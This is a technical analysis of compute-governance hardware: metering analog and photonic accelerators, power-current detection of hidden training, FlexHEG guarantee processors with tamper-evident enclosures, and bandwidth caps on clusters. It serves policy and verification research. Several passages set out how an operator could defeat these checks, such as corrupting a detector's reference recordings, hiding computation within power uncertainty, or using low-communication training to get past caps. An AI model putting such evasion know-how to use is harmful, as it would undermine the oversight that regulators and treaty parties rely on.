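Some analog machines do not convert every sum to digital form. Microsoft's optical computer reads out its 16 values only after about nine rounds of its analog loop. Each round uses 256 weights, so the loop does the equivalent of 9 × 2 × 256 = 4,608 operations for 16 output conversions, or 288 operations per conversion. A meter that counts conversions and assumes a single matrix-vector product would record only 2 × 16 = 32 operations per conversion, understating the work about ninefold.

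The controller could estimate the number of rounds by timing the loop from loading a problem to reading the answer. But rounds after the values have settled do nothing useful. An owner who left the loop running for a microsecond would be charged for 50 rounds of 20 nanoseconds each, even if the values had settled after nine. A fixed charge per problem, based on how long typical problems take to settle, would probably suit a licence better, but it would be less reliable evidence of how much computation took place.

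Chaining arrays causes a similar undercount. If a designer fed the analog outputs of one 256 × 256 array directly into another, each final conversion would represent 1,024 operations. Errors would accumulate from one array to the next, which limits the chain's length, but a regulator would still need to inspect the design to know how many arrays each converter served.

The meter also needs a broad definition of a converter. The control chip in Lightelligence's PACE reduces each result to a single bit, so a meter that recognised only multi-bit converters would miss all of PACE's rounds. If the meter counted each threshold comparison as a conversion, the usual formula would work, with each 64-input comparison representing 128 operations. According to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*, Le Gallo and colleagues replaced the conventional converters in IBM's chip with a read-out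 that encodes electric charge as time, which takes longer on large columns. This read-out still produces one reading per column, so a meter could still count the readings.

### Spiking chips

Operation counts suit spiking chips less well because these chips' artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses and mostly stay idle between them. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that thresholds based on floating-point operations (FLOPs) therefore do not apply to such hardware and could miss powerful systems.

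The operation count for a network of pulsing neurons can depend on how a chip runs it. Suppose a network has a million neurons, each with 1,000 connections and firing ten times a second. A chip that performs one addition per connection for every pulse would perform 10¹⁰ additions per second. A digital chip that simulated the same network by recalculating every connection each millisecond would perform 2 × 10¹² operations per second, 200 times as many. A regulator could meter pulses multiplied by connections per neuron, but would have to decide how that number relates to a threshold written for ordinary networks.

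Kashif and colleagues' main example is less convincing. They cite a test in which 16 cards carrying IBM's NorthPole chip produced 28,356 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, with about 73 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia H100. The cards ran an ordinary language model with 3 billion 4-bit weights. At two operations per weight for each token, that is about 170 trillion operations per second, so the usual unit works well enough. The H100 also handled one request at a time while NorthPole handled 28, which makes the efficiency gap look larger. And the test used a finished model, whereas the EU threshold applies to training.

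One of two other measures Kashif and colleagues propose is the energy a chip uses to produce an answer on a standard benchmark. Intel's Loihi 2 needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs. This measures efficiency, so a regulator could use it to work out how much a chip had computed only if the chip had spent its time on the benchmark.

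The other measure is more useful for metering:

weight-change ratio = weights changed during a period / total weights

A low, steady ratio suggests the chip is running a finished model, while a sudden rise suggests learning or tampering. The idea could also work for analog memory chips, where a counter in the circuit that programs the cells would record every change. Constant rewriting would be good evidence of training on a chip that keeps a network in place for weeks, but very weak evidence on EnCharge's EN100, which swaps weights in and out during ordinary use.

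### Converters as a control point

Analog accelerators depend on converters, so a government might try to restrict those. The United States already restricts some of them. Entry 3A001 of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (version of 12 August 2026) covers analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) above certain speeds and sets separate limits for chips that also store or process the converted data.

| Resolution | Stand-alone ADC: controlled above | ADC in a chip that stores or processes the data: controlled above |
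|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 bits | 1,300 million samples per second | 1,300 million |
| 10 or 11 bits | 600 million | 1,000 million |
| 12 or 13 bits | 400 million | 1,000 million |
| 14 or 15 bits | 250 million | 400 million |
| 16 bits or more | 65 million | 180 million |

The entry covers stand-alone digital-to-analog converters (DACs) only at resolutions of 10 bits or more. A 10- or 11-bit DAC is covered if it exceeds 3,500 million updates per second. For 12 bits or more, the threshold can be as low as 1,250 million if the DAC also meets a standard for settling time or signal purity. The limits for chips that process converted data apply only to analog-to-digital conversion.

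These rules fit equipment with a few very fast or precise converters, such as radar receivers. AI accelerators tend to use many modest ones, and the rules add converters' rates together only if they are interleaved, meaning they take turns sampling the same signal. An array of 256 8-bit converters, each running at 100 million samples per second, takes 25.6 billion samples per second in total. That is nearly 20 times the limit, but under the rules the array's rate is only 100 million, far below the limit.

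Low resolution can also keep converters outside the ADC thresholds, which start at 8 bits. RAELLA uses 7-bit converters, and PACE needs only one-bit comparisons. A board with programmable logic and a few fast converters, like the one that drives the photonic prototype of Meyer and colleagues, is more likely to reach a threshold. eCFR applies the limits for integrated converters to chips that combine programmable logic with ADCs.

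Adding up the rates of all the channels would close the gap but also cover a lot of ordinary electronics. A 12-megapixel camera sensor running at 120 frames per second converts 1.44 billion values per second, which would exceed the limit for a 10-bit integrated converter. Multiplying the total rate by 2M would separate accelerators from cameras, but the result is the accelerator's operations per second, which a regulator could control directly. Restricting stand-alone converters might slow an owner who wanted to build a replacement control board, but it would not stop one who could use many slow converters instead of a few fast ones.

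Building a meter or licence check into an accelerator's converters is a better option than controlling exports of stand-alone converters. A licensed chip could stop converting results once its allowance ran out.

### Measuring supply current from outside

An inspector who does not trust the chip's own counters could measure the electricity it draws. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by clamping a coil around one of an Nvidia H200's supply cables and recording 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training a small language model or running one.

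The detector learned only from work the operator had declared: reading prompts, generating text and idling. It divided the recordings into five-second windows and flagged any that looked unlike the declared work. Kimpson then tried to hide training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once and lowering the GPU's power limit. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows. On a day of recordings set aside for testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

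That false-alarm rate is less certain than it looks because the GPU was idle for almost all of those 8.8 hours and generated text for only about 29 minutes. Seeing no false alarms in 29 minutes is still compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 per hour. Ansari noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured false positives for detecting training from power use, so even a loose bound is progress, though a data centre with thousands of chips would need a much tighter one.

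The method also depends heavily on the recordings being made honestly. The detector uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set its alarm threshold. When idling was missing from both sets, the alarm sounded for 99.97% of idle time, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. When idling was missing only from the first set, the threshold rose, and the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

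A dishonest operator could cause the same silent failure by training during the recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold let the best-hidden training run escape detection completely. The detector still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so testing it with that would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and test the detector with hidden training that closely resembles declared work. They should also record on several days, because in a rougher test, a detector based on a few minutes from one day flagged 29% of identical work on other days.

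An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared, which may not have been training. The experiment used one GPU and a small model, and the evasion methods did not adapt to the detector.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

Recognising a type of work is easier than measuring its amount. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation could fit within the uncertainty of a power reading. On A100 GPUs, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many transistors as possible. An operator can therefore reduce the energy that declared work uses and run hidden computation with the energy saved.

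Suppose the inspector has confirmed that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers. Its energy cost then lies between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while hidden 8-bit work can cost as little as 0.51. If declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity, the hidden work could amount to

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

as a share of everything the GPU could do in 16-bit arithmetic over the same period. The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the GPU uses when it is not computing. The result can exceed 1 because the GPU performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, and the remaining 58% of its time has room for 2 × 0.58 = 1.16.

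This is a worst case that real schedules may not reach. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the GPU's capacity without changing its total energy use. Their limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can rerun the declared work and observe the GPU's clock speed, and if the hidden work resembles two language-model workloads that the team measured. But no deployable method lets an outside inspector observe the clock speed, and without that observation the limit stays at about 1 even if inspectors rerun the work. The study also relied on the GPU's own energy counter, so an external meter would add uncertainty.

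The two results are compatible because the detector uses patterns in the current over time, whereas the limit on hidden computation uses only total energy. Together they suggest that current sensing is more useful for checking a declaration than for metering operations.

### What would have to hold for analog cores

Both studies measured digital GPUs, and three differences could change the results on analog hardware.

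Energy use may be a poor measure of how much computation a chip does. Where converters use most of the power, the current mainly reflects the number of conversions. A 256-row array could use nearly the same converter energy with 16 active rows as with all 256, so the energy per operation might vary 16-fold, compared with twofold for 16-bit work on the A100. An owner could declare work that uses few rows while actually using the whole array. Researchers would need to measure this range on real chips, and inspectors would probably need the controller's record of active rows in addition to energy measurements.

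Photonic cores add a large, steady power load. They need light sources, and *AI-on-Chip Systems* notes that they typically need small heaters to stabilise their temperature, which draw power even when the workload does not change. An owner who controls the heaters could turn them down to offset the power drawn by hidden work, much as a GPU's owner can exploit uncertainty about idle power. Fast analog loops are also hard to follow. Microsoft's loop completes 50 million rounds per second, while Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 samples per second, so it might show when a problem started and finished, but not the rounds in between.

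The hidden work would probably differ too, because Kimpson's detector looked for training hidden among inference, and analog chips mostly run inference. An inspector would therefore have to tell one network from another on the same core, while temperature and ageing gradually changed the current each produced. A useful first experiment would hide a second network among declared inference on an analog chip, check whether it can be detected, and repeat the test weeks later with the original reference recordings.

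## Guarantee processors and tamper-evident enclosures

Counters inside an accelerator depend on its maker's firmware, and power sensors outside it can miss a lot of computation. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) would instead place an independent monitor next to the accelerator and seal both in one casing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call the monitor a guarantee processor and the casing a secure enclosure. The British research funder ARIA commissioned their work, which mainly concerns agreements between rival states.

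The design suits analog accelerators in principle, because added digital parts provide the security and the analog core needs no security features of its own. But all of the core's data would have to pass through the monitor, and the enclosure would have to stay sealed while letting heat, light and data in and out.

### What the guarantee processor reads and enforces

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists five sources of evidence about an accelerator's workload: its memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic, its performance counters and its power use. An owner who wanted to disguise the workload would have to falsify every source in use and make them agree. An analog accelerator offers fewer sources, because its weights may be conductances that nobody can read back exactly and its core cannot count its own operations. The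 remaining sources are network traffic, power use and the commands sent to the controller.

The simplest record is a series of memory snapshots. At random moments, the guarantee processor stores a hash of the accelerator's memory. The developer later gives an auditor full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. This process takes skilled people a long time and exposes the developer's secrets.

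Petrie and Aarne would rather automate the check. The developer's software would declare each operation as it happened, such as multiplying two blocks of memory, and the guarantee processor would recompute a random part of the result. They suggest giving this processor about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell GPU. The guarantee processor could then sign a certificate that a training run stayed below some limit, without revealing anything else about the model. On an analog core, the recomputed values would never match exactly, so the check would have to tolerate some error.

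The guarantee processor can also enforce rules contained in its firmware. Changing the rules might require signatures from several states. Each operating licence could specify the oldest version allowed, to stop owners from keeping an earlier one. If a treaty requires only certificates, nobody has to force updates, because each certificate would show which rules applied.

### Integrated, retrofitted and firmware versions

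| Version | Where the guarantee logic runs | Who has to cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | On the accelerator chip or its board | The accelerator's maker | Cannot be added to existing accelerators |
| Retrofitted | In a replacement network card or management module, or in a spare slot | The data centre's operator, and often the maker of the replaced part | An owner can disconnect it more easily |
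| Firmware | On processors already in the accelerator or network card | Whoever signs that firmware | Only as secure as the existing hardware, and hard to audit |

A retrofitted device can also receive false data. If it reads the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the readings pass through other components, which a skilled owner could alter.

The best version for an analog accelerator depends on its packaging. Meyer and colleagues' photonic prototype already has its controller on a separate programmable board, so a retrofit would be easy to add but also easy to remove. IBM's 64-core chip has digital logic inside every core, which only an integrated version could use. Firmware might be enough for a first version on EnCharge's EN100, if its processors have secure boot.

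### The interlock

In the strongest version of FlexHEG, the guarantee processor controls the only route into and out of the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had already suggested requiring instructions to pass through a compliance processor before the main processor could load them.

A message between two accelerators would travel as follows.

1. Before the job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor obtains the public keys of the accelerators it will send to, either from a local list or from an outside body that has to approve the connections.
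2. Each guarantee processor creates a session key and sends it, encrypted, to the approved recipients.
3. When an accelerator sends data, the interlock holds the data in a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. It attaches a log of the operations behind the data and encrypts the message.
4. The receiving interlock decrypts the message, checks that nobody has altered it, updates its own log and passes the data to its accelerator.

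A chip without the session key cannot read the data, so whoever approves the connections can also limit the size of a cluster.

The log has to list each accelerator separately to avoid counting work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate entries, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators usually exchange.

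An owner could also try to hide earlier work by bringing in a partly trained model as "external data". To prevent this, the interlock could refuse large inputs unless an auditor had approved them or they were several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, splitting a run of 10²⁷ operations into ten parts would add more than two years of waiting.

The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. To control which devices communicate with each other, or to hash the incoming weights, it needs only the data format and enough speed, whether the core multiplies with transistors, currents or light. Counting operations is harder because the interlock cannot observe what happens between input and output, such as the repeated rounds in Microsoft's optical computer.

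Speed is the main cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 simple operations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so encryption would need the equivalent of this share of its computing power:

share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

That comes to 0.5% for PCIe traffic at 128 GB/s, about 3% for Nvidia's links between GPUs at 900 GB/s, and 11% for memory traffic at 3,000 GB/s. An interlock closer to the core covers more but has to be faster. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card as a compromise, since modern cards already contain encryption circuits and operators can swap them.

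However, data can often travel by routes other than the network card. In Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, the GPUs exchange data over separate links, and another network connects the rack to storage and the internet. An interlock in the network cards that connect racks would miss both. The interlock would have to be closer to each GPU, or the enclosure would have to surround the whole rack, with an interlock on every outside connection. The photonic prototype is simpler because it has one Ethernet connection to an external computer. A single interlock would cover it if the enclosure contained both the board and the optical chip.

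### How an enclosure detects intrusion

An owner who can open the casing can connect wires behind the interlock. The traditional defence is a mesh of fine conductive tracks in the casing walls. A sensor constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through a track. A battery keeps the sensor running when the power is off, so the device can last no longer than the battery.

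Newer covers need no battery because they derive the key from the mesh. Small manufacturing differences give every mesh a different set of capacitances. The device measures these at startup and turns them into a key that decrypts its other secrets. If someone has damaged the cover, the key comes out wrong. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) notes that such a device can be switched off completely but also needs faster sensing while it runs.

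*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes an envelope of this type. It measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and has two layers of 16 copper tracks, each 0.1 millimetres wide. Comparing the capacitances where the tracks cross gives 128 values, which take 50 milliseconds to measure and contain at most 560 bits of randomness. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide destroys two tracks and removes about 80 of those bits.

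Temperature also changes the values, so the device has to correct small errors before it computes the key, but too much correction would also undo the changes caused by drilling. Garb and colleagues measured 115 covers that work this way. Warming from 20 to 60 °C shifted some values by up to two-thirds of the standard deviation between them. In a simulation, their error-correcting code kept 100 bits of a 306-bit secret safe from an attacker who had drilled through the cover. Correcting for temperature without hiding damage would be harder in an AI accelerator than in most security modules, because a single Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts.

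Radio sensing can protect a larger space without wrapping anything. Two antennas inside a metal case measure how radio waves travel between them, and any new object changes the measurement. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) used a robot to push needles through holes in the lids of two cases. In an empty case, the sensor detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres deep.

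They then spent 10 days testing a working server while its processor load rose and fell, inserting a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. They set the alarm threshold high enough to avoid any false alarms. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and cheap radio chips detected it at 90 to 108. These counts exclude about 30% of the positions the needle could reach, where the antennas gave poor coverage. One measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 milliseconds with the cheap chips, which could be too slow against a quick attack.

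An attacker who can copy the enclosure could practise tampering with the copy. This is especially relevant to governance, because the owner of a data centre has thousands of identical servers to practise on. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by adding a panel of 64 switchable reflectors, which change the radio pattern unpredictably.

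The sensor misses more insertions when it uses less radio spectrum. In a test inside a desktop computer, it detected a thin needle at all 250 positions when its signals covered 7 gigahertz. Using that much spectrum might break radio regulations, but with only 20 megahertz the sensor missed 77% of insertions. Across 50 random settings of the reflectors, the miss rate at the same frequency ranged from 36% to 70%, so a designer would have to choose the setting carefully.

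### Response and certification

Erasing the device's keys is enough for verification alone, because inspectors can investigate why the accelerator has stopped signing reports. To enforce rules against an owner who is openly breaking them, the enclosure must disable the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest charged capacitors that would send a destructive voltage through the chip, or thousands of tiny one-time switches that would permanently change its circuits. The capacitors could be retrofitted, but the switches have to be part of the chip's design.

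False alarms then become expensive, because operators would lose 1,000 accelerators a year if each of 100,000 enclosures gave one false alarm per century. Petrie and colleagues would also keep tamper detection separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely.

Analog hardware needs a tamper response that disables the core itself, because erasing the controller's keys, or even destroying the controller, would leave a photonic chip intact and usable with a new controller. A high voltage might damage the chip's modulators, but a designer would have to test that. Petrie and Aarne also mention encrypting an accelerator's tuning coefficients with a key from the cover. This would work poorly for an analog core, since an owner who had opened the casing could measure the coefficients again.

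Security modules for banks and cloud companies already use similar protection. The US standard for them, FIPS 140, has four levels, and modules at level 3 or above must detect physical attacks and erase their secrets. Staat and colleagues give two examples. Amazon's level 3 key-storage module is a metal case with a switch that detects removal of its cover. IBM's 4767, a level 4 module, has a mesh around its circuits and sensors for voltage and temperature.

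In April 2025, only four devices had a level 4 certificate, according to Petrie and Aarne. IBM and Private Machines sold them, and neither had published much about how the protection works. Researchers had broken an older IBM module. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters more for licences than for secrets, since a thief may need to open only one device to steal a secret.

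Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no standard existed for tamper protection suited to AI chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set requirements for shielded racks and for accelerators that protect a model even during a physical attack on the hardware. But these requirements are meant to stop thieves, so they can depend on the data centre's owner to guard the building, whereas a treaty's requirements cannot.

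### Four shapes of hardware

Security modules are usually small, run cool and rarely need repair. The table applies the enclosure to four types of accelerator. The entries for wafer-scale and photonic hardware are inferences from how such machines work, because the FlexHEG proposals do not discuss either.

| Hardware | What the seal could surround | What has to cross it | After a fault inside |
|---|---|---|---|
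| PCIe card | The whole card | Heat, power, one connector | The operator replaces the card |
| Liquid-cooled tray | The tray, or the whole rack | Heat or coolant, power, links to other trays | One failed part can take four GPUs out of service |
| Wafer-scale system | The wafer, its cold plate and an interlock | A great deal of heat and power, network links | The whole machine stops |
| Photonic module with external lasers | The core, controller and converters | Heat, power, data, laser light | The operator replaces the module, but can change lasers freely |

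A **PCIe card**, such as IBM's 4767 or the cards that carry Lightmatter's photonic processors, is the easiest to seal. Its single connector is a natural place for an interlock, but cooling is difficult. A protective layer between the chip and its heat sink has to be very thin and conduct heat well, while one that also surrounds the heat sink needs openings for air. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these openings with metal foam, which blocks any straight path for a probe, and using radio sensing to check the foam's shape.

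A liquid-cooled tray in one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks contains four GPUs and two CPUs. Coolant pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, but each pipe would be a possible way in. Alternatively, a sealed coolant loop inside the tray could transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid would pass through.

For trays, repairs are a bigger problem than cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If only a tenth of all the stops had required opening an enclosure, someone would have opened one nearly every day. Each opening would give the owner a chance to tamper unless an inspector watched. Spare GPUs inside the seal would reduce the number of openings. This works best where every GPU connects to a central switch, as in Nvidia's racks. It works less well for Google's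 TPUs, which are arranged in a grid, because a single failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

A **wafer-scale system**, such as those made by Cerebras, uses an entire silicon wafer as one chip. A single enclosure would protect the computing power of many ordinary accelerators, along with all the connections between the wafer's cores, but an attacker who broke it would gain access to all of that. Pumps and power supplies are probably more likely to fail than the wafer, so a designer should leave them outside the enclosure. The cold plate would have to stay inside because removing it would expose the wafer.

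A **photonic module** needs an opening for light. Lasers wear out and are sensitive to heat, so there is good reason to keep them outside the enclosure and bring the light in through a fibre. This fibre adds little risk if it carries only steady light and the circuits that add data to the light are inside. But an owner could vary the laser's brightness to send inputs to the core, bypassing the interlock. A light sensor at the entrance could raise an alarm if the brightness changed faster than a normal laser's would. Any fibre that carries data should end at a converter inside the enclosure so that the interlock can read the signal.

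The opening for the fibre also needs protection. A bare fibre is about 0.125 millimetres thick, less than half the width of the drill that Garb and colleagues' envelope can detect, but a fibre connector is several millimetres wide. To keep the opening narrow, the maker should fix the fibre permanently in the wall and put the connector outside. Radio sensing may not detect an extra fibre, since Staat and colleagues tested it only with metal needles.

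Despite these problems, an enclosure would do more for Meyer and colleagues' photonic prototype than for most GPUs. Sealing the optical chip and its control board together would make it much harder to replace the controller or send the two parts to different countries.

### Time and early versions

Petrie and Aarne think a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working FlexHEG system. They estimate that adapting existing tamper evidence to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could use the results in one to three years. Designing an open-source guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years. If the parts were easy to fit to existing accelerators, deployment could follow in two to four years.

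The integrated version would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs, and that the new chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Even if work had started when they published in April 2025, only the fastest retrofit could have met that date. Analog accelerators could skip most of the replacement period because few are in use. A maker could include the parts in its first widely sold product if a customer or regulator gave it a reason to.

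It is unclear whether anyone has built a complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but it would still need an interlock and an enclosure to match the full design. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. A modified network card might serve a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. The system might erase its startup code if a sensor detected an intruder. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed would be much harder.

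Inspectors could start with physical checks of the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it highly feasible to count chips by their unique identifiers within a year, and to have both sides monitor everything that enters or leaves the data centre within two years. These checks could reveal missing chips but not what the remaining ones compute.

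Rival states would also have to trust the enclosure's designer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that commercial designs may not be secure enough for a treaty, and that physical defences are harder to verify than software or circuit logic. They suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside another's, and requiring two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, to agree on every output. In their example, this raises the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip. The extra layer would be hardest to add to air-cooled and photonic hardware, because the air or fibre would have to pass through both walls.

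## Limits on interconnect bandwidth and cluster size

FlexHEG's interlock would control which accelerators exchange data. A cap on bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, would limit cluster size more simply. Each small group of chips would work normally, but a large training run spread across many groups would be slow. Like the interlock, a cap would not depend on how the cores compute.

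### Why large training runs need fast links

In ordinary large-scale training, many workers, each a chip or a group of chips, hold copies of the model and process different data. At each step, every worker computes its own gradients, which are the numbers used to adjust the weights. The workers then average their gradients so that their copies stay identical. The amount of data they exchange depends on how many weights the model has and on the number format, not on the type of core.

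Faster cores need faster links. If a photonic core halved the computing time per step, the links would have to deliver the same gradients in half the time to keep up.

Inference needs far less communication, because each copy of the model answers its own requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They assume that a training step takes 10 seconds and that each worker sends and receives one full set of two-byte gradients:

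2 × 671 billion × 2 bytes / 10 seconds ≈ 270 GB/s

For inference, they assume a group of 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s

These are rough figures, but training needs more than 100,000 times as much bandwidth, which seems to leave plenty of room for a cap.

### The fixed set

RAND's 2024 report on offline licensing also proposed the fixed set, a group of chips that can communicate fast with one another but only slowly with any others. O'Gara and colleagues describe a possible design in which the maker assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each to connect only to the others. A root of trust checks the pod and disables chips if someone changes their firmware or connects extra chips. If the pod's membership is permanent, a failed chip cannot be replaced.

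An adjustable cap would avoid this. Each chip would exchange data with only a limited number of other chips, after checking their cryptographic identities. A regulator could raise or lower the limit, but so could anyone able to forge the regulator's instructions.

A few compromised chips could undermine either version by carrying gradients between otherwise uncompromised pods, whereas an owner has to defeat a licence on every chip.

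Ansari traces one limit, less than 1 GB/s of bandwidth outside an authorised pod, to a request for comments from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau issued the request with its October 2023 chip export rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By comparison, Nvidia's links between H100s carry 900 GB/s.

Ansari considers caps inside chips speculative and caps on external infrastructure near-term. In April 2026 he found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other large computations.

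### What 1 GB/s would stop

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and each gradient takes two bytes, for a total of 140 GB. In a common averaging method, each worker sends almost 140 GB of partial sums, followed by almost 140 GB of finished averages:

2 × 70 billion × 2 bytes = 280 GB per worker per step

Transferring 280 GB over a single 1 GB/s link takes 280 seconds. If the computation takes 10 seconds and the transfer has to wait for it, training takes 29 times as long as it would with instant communication.

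The result is very different if the limit applies to each chip. A pod of 256 chips, each with its own 1 GB/s allowance, can divide the transfer:

280 GB / 256 GB/s ≈ 1.1 seconds per step

That makes training only 11% slower. A change in the training method can have a similar effect. If the whole pod shares one 1 GB/s link but synchronises only once every 500 steps, the average delay is

280 seconds / 500 ≈ 0.6 seconds per step

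or about 6%. A regulator therefore has to set the cap for the pod as a whole and choose it according to how little communication training can manage with.

### Training with less communication

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which dates from 2023, synchronises workers rarely. Each worker trains alone for many steps, then the workers average their changes to the model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes two successors. Streaming DiLoCo synchronises one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the transfer need not delay the computation. Decoupled DiLoCo tolerates hardware failures and can use different kinds of chips in one run.

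Ansari reports decentralised training of models with up to 10 billion parameters at ordinary internet speeds. Covenant-72B, which Rahman calls the largest published run based on DiLoCo, has 72.7 billion parameters. Its developers compressed the exchanged data by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality, and the hardware spent 94.5% of its time computing. The model matched Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model of similar size, after training on substantially fewer tokens.

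The run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has published a run of this kind at frontier scale.

Rahman estimates how much useful computation would be lost at larger scales. One part of the loss comes from synchronising only every H steps:

efficiency = 1 − α × log₁₀(H)

For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so synchronising every 50 steps causes a loss of about 9%. Extending the formula to 500 steps gives about 13%. Compressing the data 150-fold adds 1% to the loss. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many workers that have trained on different data, though it is smaller for larger models. In Rahman's scenarios, 15% to 90% of the useful computation remains after this averaging.

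These formulas come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 workers, so the frontier figures are extrapolations. Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training could exceed existing regulatory thresholds, though at a higher cost.

The table applies these methods to the 70-billion-weight example. Each entry is the average transfer time per training step.

| Cap for the whole pod | Synchronise every step | Every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold |
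|---|---|---|---|
| 256 GB/s | 1.1 seconds | 0.002 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 1 GB/s | 280 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| 125 MB/s | 37 minutes | 4.5 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 MB/s | 3.2 days | 9.3 minutes | 3.8 seconds |

The last column assumes that the two savings combine perfectly. They may not, because workers might have to receive each other's compressed updates separately instead of as one average. Even so, 1 GB/s looks like far too high a limit for a model that fits inside a pod.

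### Setting a cap from what inference needs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a much lower limit on four Nvidia A100 GPUs in two servers. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s, and video generation needed less because each clip took longer to compute. They chose 1 MB/s as the limit.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a basic version of DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. Each synchronisation still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, so the monitor easily detected the training.

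The 1 MB/s limit would not suit a larger pod. By the paper's own estimate, 72 busy GPUs need 1.4 MB/s for text alone. Loading a model also exceeds the limit, so a real system would need an exception, such as a trusted server that checks the weights before passing them on. The monitoring software runs on the owner's machines, and the paper acknowledges that the owner could easily falsify its readings.

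Lucid Computing, which develops verification systems, suggests in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* capping traffic for a rack of 72 GPUs at 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s). This is about twice the traffic of the heaviest legitimate use the brief considers, in which customers send many images. According to the table, such a cap would hardly slow compressed training of a 70-billion-weight model.

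Lucid Computing therefore also relies on limited pod memory. DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in each worker, and training takes about 6 to 10 times as much memory as inference. If a pod has just enough memory to serve the largest permitted model, a model ten times larger would need about 60 times the pod's memory to train. An owner could split the model across pods, but the pods would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. The design would make this harder by assigning incoming requests to pods at random.

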